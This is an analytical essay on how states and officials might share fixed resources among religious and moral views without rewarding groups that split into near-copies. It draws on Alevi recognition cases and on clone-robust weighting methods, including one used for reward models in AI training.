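In 2005 a group of Alevis in Turkey petitioned the prime minister for public religious services and legal recognition of cemevis as places of worship (Yildirim 2016). The state already provided such services to citizens who followed the majority form of Islam. Later, 203 of the petitioners took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

In *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (2016), the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, found a violation of Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights by 12 votes to 5, and discrimination under Article 14 by 16 votes to 1. For the discrimination finding, the Court relied on the principle, as summarised by Law & Religion UK, that if a state chooses to create rights beyond those in the Convention, it must not discriminate in applying them. Several judges argued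 in a partly dissenting opinion on Article 9 that the earlier registration cases were different, because the groups in those cases had been denied legal personality or had lost it.

The discrimination argument avoids part of the counting problem. A court can compare how the state treats Alevis and Sunnis without deciding whether they belong to one religion or two, since members of the same religion can also be treated unequally. But the argument does not settle what equal treatment would be. The Alevis could have asked for the same amount of money as the Sunnis, an amount proportional to their numbers, or the same kind of service wherever enough people wanted it. These options cost very different amounts when one group is much larger.

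Some changes had begun before the judgment. Religion Clause's *European Court Says Turkey Violated Rights of Alevi Community* (2016) relays press reports that a Turkish court had ordered the government to pay the expenses of cemevis, the Alevi places of worship, and that the prime minister had said they would gain legal status. The Strasbourg court awarded the applicants no money for the harm and treated its finding of a violation as sufficient.

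### How the tests compare

The authorities in these cases used six tests, sometimes several at once.

| Test | Effect on splitting | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the existing body (Moldova) | Stops almost every split | Anyone who has left |
| Self-definition (Austria, in part) | Hardly limits it | Groups already on the list, if the benefit is fixed |
| Minimum membership (Austria) | Limits the number of parts | Small groups |
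| Years of existence (Austria) | Delays it | New groups, sincere or not |
| Different doctrine (Austria) | Stops copies, but rewards invented differences | Groups that split over leadership |
| One organisation per listed current (Netherlands) | Stops it | Minorities within each current |

Self-definition was an unclear test in practice, because in Austria it supported both sides. The Alevis defined themselves as Muslims, which the minister used to place them in the existing community, but that community defined Islam in a way that excluded them. The 2010 ruling settled whose definition mattered by favouring the people asking for separate status. This is probably the only choice consistent with neutrality, but it means that anyone who wants to be counted separately has already met most of the test.

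Membership numbers are easier to check. The 60,000 Alevis whom the Vienna association claimed to represent could form 200 registered communities of 300 members each, but only three recognised societies of 16,000. Both figures count each person only once, because Austria bars a supporter from belonging to another registered or recognised religion. A broad definition of membership like the federation's makes that rule hard to apply. The higher threshold would exclude a small religion, however distinctive its beliefs.

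A waiting period discourages invented splits, because few people will keep up a pretence for 20 years to gain a share. But it also makes sincere new groups wait, while groups already on the list when the rule came in never have to. The Austrian applicants complained that parliament had recognised the Coptic Orthodox Church by a special law in 2003, without the usual wait. In September 2010 the Constitutional Court struck out the required numbers of years, leaving only the condition that a group must already be a registered community.

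The doctrine test would have worked badly in Moldova, where both churches were Orthodox. An official comparing their beliefs might easily have found no difference and left the members of the new church without a legal place to worship. The test also favours groups that can afford experts. The Austrian federation needed years of litigation, an opinion from two professors and repeated redrafting to establish its distinctness, or at least the appearance of it.

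Only the Dutch rule reliably prevented groups from splitting for gain. A second Muslim or Hindu organisation could not add to the hours allotted to its religious current, and it could lose them all by refusing to cooperate. The rule disadvantaged groups like the Alevis and Ahmadis, whose access to airtime depended on staying on good terms with larger groups. The 2004 preference for breadth gave them some protection, since applicants who wanted to look representative had reason to include small groups. That protection weakened once follower numbers could decide between applicants.

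The Dutch courts accepted a limit of one organisation per current, while the Austrian and Strasbourg judges were suspicious of anything similar. The difference may be partly due to the kind of benefit involved. Austria and Moldova were deciding who could have a legal status, and a state can register another church without taking much from the others. Dutch airtime came out of a fixed number of hours that the minister set each year, so every new current would have cut the hours of the rest. Moral views that divided a fixed resource would likewise lose part of their share whenever a new view was counted.

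## Letting similar views share one portion

A society that divides a fixed resource could take each new view's share mainly from the views most like it. If a church split into two denominations, they would share the church's portion, and the utilitarians and environmentalists would keep theirs. Officials could arrange this by sorting views into families or by measuring how much each pair of views differs.

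### Dividing down a tree

Sorting views into families produces a tree. An official first divides the 100 units equally among the families, then divides each family's portion equally among its members. In the running example, the three families are utilitarianism, the religious tradition and the environmental ethic. Each family gets 33.3 units, so each of the religious tradition's three denominations gets 11.1.

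If the smallest denomination splits in two, the religious family has four members with 8.3 units each. The two new denominations together have 16.7 units, up from 11.1, and the increase comes entirely from the other two denominations. The official could prevent this too by adding a third level to the tree, so that the two new denominations divide the old one's 11.1 units and nobody else loses anything. With enough levels, each further split reduces only the shares within its own branch.

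However, a tradition can still gain by splitting at the top level of the tree. Suppose the largest denomination persuades the official that it is a family of its own. There are now four families with 25 units each, and two of them belong to the religious tradition, which therefore has 50. The largest denomination gets 25 units and the other two get 12.5 each. All three are better off than before, so none has a reason to object. This is the earlier formula for splitting with n = 3 and k = 2.

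| Families recognised | Utilitarians | Religious tradition | Environmentalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, religious, environmental | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Utilitarian, two religious, environmental | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Secular, religious | 25 | 50 | 25 |

As the last row shows, the religious tradition could also reach 50 units by arguing that the other two views belong to a single secular family. Both arguments are about the top level because a place there brings the most units. If three families each have ten members, each member gets 3.3 units, but a member that the official made into a fourth family would get 25.

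Dutch broadcasting worked like a two-level tree, except that the organisations within a current had to agree on how to use its hours. Equal shares at the lower level would have protected the Alevis and the Ahmadiyya better, because each group would have had its own hours and would not have needed seats on a joint board.

Some views fit more than one family. The pleasure-maximising church, for example, could belong with the denominations or with the utilitarians. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, mention statistical methods that give an item partial membership of several groups. Suppose the church is half a member of each family, and each family divides its 33.3 units in proportion to membership. The church gets 11.1 units from the utilitarian family and 4.8 from the religious one, or 15.9 in all. As a full member of only one family, it would get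 16.7 units from the utilitarians or 8.3 from the denominations. It therefore does best by calling itself utilitarian, because that family has fewer members.

### How a menu changes the way people divide money

The families on the list may also affect the judgement of the people who approve it. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* cites work by Benartzi and Thaler on investors who split their savings equally between the funds on offer. Investors often put four-fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, but similar investors often put only one-fifth into bonds when offered one bond fund and four share funds. Psychologists call this kind of effect partition dependence, because the result depends on how the options are divided.

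Grouping the funds helps only if the groups are right. An investor who divides her money equally between the headings "bonds" and "shares" puts half into each, however many funds are under each heading. If the provider replaces "bonds" with "government bonds" and "company bonds", dividing equally puts two-thirds of her money into bonds. The same problem arises at the top of the tree.

The property-rights paper considers whether its own proposal, that the donor J should split her money 60 to 40 between two theories, makes the same mistake. Its author replies that the 60 to 40 split still seems right to him on reflection, while proportional responses to factual uncertainty don't. He also argues that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty in ways that could make proportional division rational only for moral uncertainty. This reply helps him more than it helps a supporter of equal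 shares, because J's split depends on her credences and stays the same if someone lists her theories in finer detail, while equal shares depend on how the theories are listed, just as the investors' choices do.

An investor who notices her mistake can also correct it by deciding how much risk she wants, regardless of the options she is offered. An official dividing resources among moral views has no comparable figure. If she had one, she could use it to set the shares and wouldn't need the equal-share rule.

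### Sharing by degree

A tree requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two views belong together. Suppose an official dividing 100 units groups two views if they give different verdicts in fewer than 20% of test cases. Two views that differ in 19% of cases share a portion, so they get 25 units each and a distant rival gets 50. If one of the two changes its verdict in a few cases and the difference reaches 20%, each of the three views gets 33.3 units, and the rival loses 16.7 units because of a small change in another view.

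Berriaud and Wattenhofer look for rules that avoid such jumps. They focus mainly on benchmarks, sets of tests for comparing AI models. A benchmark with many nearly identical tests unfairly favours models that do well on that kind of test. They propose a weighting function, which takes a set of items and the distances between them and returns each item's share of the total.

The distances must have three properties of ordinary distances. An item is at distance zero from itself, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. The fraction of test cases on which two moral views disagree has all three properties. For example, if A and B disagree on 10% of cases, and B and C disagree on 10%, then A and C disagree on at most 20%.

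*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a stricter version of the conditions, which limits how fast shares can change as distances change. The table restates them for moral views.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positivity | Every view gets something |
| Symmetry | Views in matching positions get equal shares |
| Clone fairness | Two views that are nearly alike get nearly equal shares |
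| Continuity | Small changes in the views cause only small changes in the shares |
| Locality | Adding a near-copy of one view barely affects views beyond a set distance |

The equal-share rule meets the first four conditions because it gives every view the same amount. It fails locality because adding a near-copy of any view reduces the share of every existing view.

### Exact sharing and equal treatment

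Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that clone fairness conflicts with a natural requirement that is stronger than locality. The requirement is that near-copies together receive exactly what one of them would have received alone. Their example uses four points in space, but it also works with three groups of utilitarians and a distant religious tradition. Suppose the Northern and Southern Utilitarians agree almost completely, and the Western Utilitarians differ from both a little more.

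If there were only one group of utilitarians, it would get 50 units and the religious tradition would get 50. With exact sharing, the Northern and Western groups would split the utilitarian portion, getting 25 units each. The Southern group is a near-copy of the Northern one, so these two would split the Northern group's 25 units, getting 12.5 each. The Western group would then get twice as much as the Northern group, however small the differences among the three become. Clone fairness rules this out because the three groups are nearly alike.

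If all three groups instead differ equally from one another, each gets 16.7 units by symmetry. When the differences are tiny, this case is almost identical to the previous one, but the Western group's share has fallen from 25 units to 16.7. Exact sharing can therefore make shares jump when views barely change. Berriaud and Wattenhofer choose to keep clone fairness and accept that a group of near-copies may get somewhat more than one view would.

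A three-level tree gives the first result because it puts the Northern and Southern groups on one branch and the Western group on another. A two-level tree gives the second. The choice of tree greatly affects the Western Utilitarians' share, even though they differ very little from the other groups.

### Averaging over every cut-off

Berriaud and colleagues use every cut-off up to some maximum instead of choosing one. For a given cut-off r, their method has three steps.

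1. Link every pair of views whose distance is r or less.
2. Put two views in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other views.
3. Give each class an equal share, and divide it equally among the views in the class.

The method repeats these steps for each value of r and averages the results. The examples here set the maximum r to 0.5 and weight all values from 0 to 0.5 equally.

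Suppose the Northern and Southern Utilitarians are 0.02 apart, the Western Utilitarians are 0.1 from each of them, and the religious tradition is more than 0.5 from all three. When r is below 0.02, no views are linked, so each of the four gets 25 units. When r is between 0.02 and 0.1, the Northern and Southern Utilitarians form one class and get 16.7 units each, while the Western Utilitarians and the religious tradition get 33.3 each. When r is above 0.1, the three utilitarian groups form one class and get 16.7 units each, and the religious tradition gets 50. These ranges make up 4%, 16% and 80% of the values of r.

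| View | Equal shares | Tree with three levels | Tree with two levels | Average over cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Utilitarians | 25 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 17 |
| Southern Utilitarians | 25 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 17 |
| Western Utilitarians | 25 | 25 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Religious tradition | 25 | 50 | 50 | 46.3 |

The Western group gets slightly more than the other two because it is slightly more distinct, and the difference would shrink to zero as the groups became more alike. The three utilitarian groups together get 53.7 units, compared with the 50 a single view would get and the 75 they get under equal shares.

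The method also greatly changes the case of Tracy, whose 98 versions of prioritarianism outnumbered one version of utilitarianism. Suppose any two versions of prioritarianism are 0.1 apart, which is possible if all 98 agree on 80% of cases and any two disagree on half of the rest. Utilitarianism is more than 0.5 from all of them. When r is below 0.1, there are 99 classes, and the 98 versions together get 98/99 of the total, or about 0.99. When r is 0.1 or more, they form one class and get half. Their average share is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.60. Utilitarianism gets about 40 units out of 100, instead of the 1 unit it gets under equal shares.

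Registering more versions wouldn't help the prioritarians much. As long as the versions are 0.1 apart, their total cannot exceed 0.6, even if there are a million. Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which depends on how widely the versions are spread, not on how many there are.

The method was developed for social media, where one group can flood a feed with variations on a single message. If a feed has 30 posts and an attacker adds 300, the new posts make up 91% of the feed. In a small test on artificial data, 20 variations of one post were added to a feed of 26. When every post had equal weight, the variations took up close to half of the feed. With the new method, their share was about the same as that of a few independent posts.

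The test also reduced the share of six similar posts that represented independent users who happened to agree. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because distances between posts can't show whether people coordinated. This is a serious drawback on social media, where the number of people saying the same thing is evidence of how much support it has. It matters less for moral views under the equal-share rule, which already ignores how many people hold a view.

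### Views that spread out

A group can defeat the method by making its views differ enough. Suppose three views lie on a line, with neighbours 0.3 apart and the outer two 0.6 apart, and there is one distant rival. When r is below 0.3, no views are linked and the three get three-quarters of the total. When r is between 0.3 and 0.5, the middle view is linked to both outer views, but they aren't linked to each other. No two views have the same links, so there are still four classes, and the three views still get three-quarters, as they would under equal shares.

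If the three were all 0.3 from one another, they would be in one class whenever r was 0.3 or more, and would get 0.65. A group therefore does better with a middle and two wings than with three factions equally far apart.

Berriaud and colleagues recognise that attackers could place copies just far enough apart to avoid sharing. They argue that an attacker would then have to write messages that really differ, and that a message loses its effect as it moves away from the original. The argument is weaker for moral views, because a group could move 0.3 away from its allies just by adopting different rulings on imaginary cases.

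Filling in a line with more views can increase their combined share even more than spreading views out along it. Versions of prioritarianism with different exponents probably lie on something like a line, since each is closest to the versions with slightly higher and lower exponents. Suppose 98 versions are evenly spaced on a line whose ends are 0.5 apart, and utilitarianism is more than 0.5 away from all of them. For most values of r, each version has slightly different links from the next, so nearly every version forms its own class. The 98 versions together get about 0.98, barely less than the 0.99 they get under equal shares. If the ends of the line were only 0.1 apart, they would get about 0.60.

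The method can also make a view's share depend on its neighbours in an odd way. Suppose three utilitarian groups agree on everything, prioritarians are 0.25 from them, and egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, are 0.25 beyond the prioritarians on the same line. A religious tradition is far from all of these. The prioritarians get 25 units, because they always form a separate class. If the egalitarians disappear, the prioritarians join the utilitarians' class whenever r is 0.25 or more, and their share falls to 22.9 units. This gives the prioritarians a reason to found an egalitarian group if none exists.

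This problem extends beyond the version with equal classes. Berriaud and colleagues prove that, for a fixed cut-off, every rule of this kind that treats matching views alike and keeps the effects of copying local sometimes reduces a view's share when another view is removed.

### Measuring the ground that views cover

An older method from Berriaud and Wattenhofer works better when items are crowded along a line. It places each item at a point in space and an imaginary voter at every point within some distance, r, of at least one item. Each voter divides one vote equally among the items within r. An item's share is its fraction of all the votes. Two items close together have many of the same voters, so adding a copy brings in few new votes.

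On a line, with r = 0.25, a single isolated view attracts voters along a stretch of length 0.5. The 98 prioritarian versions whose ends are 0.5 apart attract voters along a stretch of length 1. Together they get 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, no matter how many versions lie between those ends. The three views spaced 0.3 apart get 0.69 instead of 0.75.

The older method places the views in a space, and the result depends on which space is chosen. If the same three views and their rival lie on a plane instead of a line, the three get 0.71, even though the distances between the views are unchanged. The newer method uses only the distances, so an extra dimension doesn't affect it. Exact shares are also hard to compute with the older method when there are many items in many dimensions, although Berriaud and Wattenhofer show how to estimate them by sampling random points. Neither method is clearly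 better for moral views, since the newer one handles continuous ranges badly and the older one requires a map of all possible moralities.

### Weights for training AI systems

Researchers who train AI language models have a similar problem with near-copies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A program then learns a "reward function" that scores each answer to fit those preferences. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the scores from the standard version of this method. That version ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the others, so it is closely related to the Borda count, which is vulnerable to clones.

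The proposed remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain the answers at three of its corners, which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer on the top edge, 0.1 to the left of the top right corner, cuts the weight of the answer at that corner from 0.375 to 0.025, and the new answer gets about 0.395. Together the two have 0.42, so adding the near-copy takes only 0.045 from the other two answers.

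Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". One AI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score before near-copies were added, and art had the highest afterward. With the weighted method, the scores hardly changed. The test used only one prompt and simulated people, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

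Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that these weights can jump. As the near-copy in the square moves towards the corner, its weight approaches 0.375 and the original's approaches zero. When the two become exact duplicates, they get 0.1875 each. Nearly identical answers can therefore have very different weights, which violates clone fairness.

The objection has less force for Procaccia and colleagues' purpose. Two nearly identical answers should get nearly identical scores, so which of them gets the weight makes little difference to the learned scores. It would matter a great deal if the answers were moral views and each kept the share it received. The Southern Utilitarians could adopt a doctrine slightly closer to everyone else's than the Northern Utilitarians' is, and take nearly all of the Northern group's share. The Northern group could then do the same to them.

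### Diversity and zero shares

People who support equal shares because they value variety could skip these conditions and look for the most varied division. The mathematician Tom Leinster has worked on measures of diversity that account for similarity between species, and one could apply them to moral views. A simple measure is the average similarity between the views assigned to two randomly chosen units of the resource. A lower average means a more diverse division.

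Suppose an ecumenical church has a similarity of 0.6 to each of two strict denominations, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to each other, on a scale where identical views have a similarity of 1. If all three get equal shares, the average similarity is 0.62. If the strict denominations get half each and the ecumenical church gets nothing, the average falls to 0.55, the lowest possible.

Moving units from the church to the strict denominations adds variety because the church resembles both. But the church's members would find this hard to accept, as would anyone who supports equal shares out of fairness to people with unpopular views. It also gives groups a reason to become extreme, since a view loses its share by having something in common with all the others. The positivity condition prevents a view from losing its whole share, but doesn't guarantee it more than a tiny one.

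### Choosing the distance

All of these methods except the tree need a number for how far apart two views are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer treat the choice of distance as outside the scope of their work. Berriaud and colleagues also take it as given, but say it should be transparent and agreed, since the income of media companies may depend on it. Benchmark researchers can draw on a large literature on measuring similarity between tasks, but there is no agreed measure for moral views, where the income at stake could be much larger.

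Each criterion for treating two views as one corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between them. Take the pleasure-maximising church and the secular society that agrees with it for different reasons, and suppose the only other views are the three denominations' common tradition and the environmental ethic. If distance depends on verdicts, the church and the society are at distance zero and get 16.7 units each. If it depends on reasons, they may be more than 0.5 from each other and from the other two views, in which case they get 25 each. An official who couldn't decide whether they were one view or two would find it no easier to choose between these two measures of distance.

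The criterion that looked most promising, whether two views would use a share in the same way, doesn't produce a proper distance. Suppose we measure the distance between two views by how much value one loses if the other decides how to use its share, taking the larger of the two losses. In the earlier example, the utilitarian would fill a galaxy with large minds and the near-utilitarian would fill it with small ones, and neither would lose more than 5% of the value if the other decided. Now add a third person who also wants small minds but thinks large ones are worthless. She is at distance zero from the near-utilitarian, because they want the same galaxy, but she would lose everything if the utilitarian decided. Her direct distance to the utilitarian is therefore 1, while the route through the near-utilitarian is at most 0.05.

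The proofs that the methods resist copying apply only if distances allow no such shortcuts. The official could remove the shortcut by setting the direct distance to 0.05 as well, but this would treat the utilitarian and the third person as near-copies even though one of them thinks the other's ideal galaxy is worth nothing.

The maximum cut-off is also a choice. The 98 prioritarian versions that are 0.1 apart together get about 0.60 with a maximum of 0.5, about 0.74 with a maximum of 0.2, and 0.99 with a maximum of 0.1. Nothing about prioritarianism shows which figure is right. Somebody has to decide how different two views must be before they stop sharing a portion, which is close to deciding when they count as two views.

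The official also needs far more information than for a simple list. With 99 views, there are 4,851 pairs, and each needs a distance. She could get all the distances from one set of test cases, though the result would again depend on who chose the cases.

A weighting function reduces the effect of her mistakes, because she doesn't have to count a doubtful case as either one view or two. Suppose two views are 0.22 apart, there is one distant rival, and she records the distance as 0.2. The rival gets 43.3 units instead of 42.7. If she had treated views as one whenever they were less than 0.21 apart, the same mistake would have given the rival 50 units instead of 33.3.

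However, the total reward for appearing different stays the same. In this example, the two views together gain 16.7 units by going from identical to 0.5 apart. With a single cut-off they gain it all at once, while with averaging they gain a third of a unit for every extra 0.01. Averaging would give groups less reason to fight over any one ruling, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate every small difference among themselves and play down the differences among their rivals.

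Choosing a distance therefore raises the question of individuation again, but it now allows intermediate answers. Nearly any sensible distance would put the Northern and Southern Utilitarians very close together and the utilitarians far from the environmentalists, so people would mostly disagree about cases in between, such as the two Alevi groups in Austria. The ministry had to either register the second community or refuse, whereas a distance would have let it give the two groups a little more than one share between them. But the groups would still have argued about whether to measure the distance by their statutes, their worship or their view of Islam.
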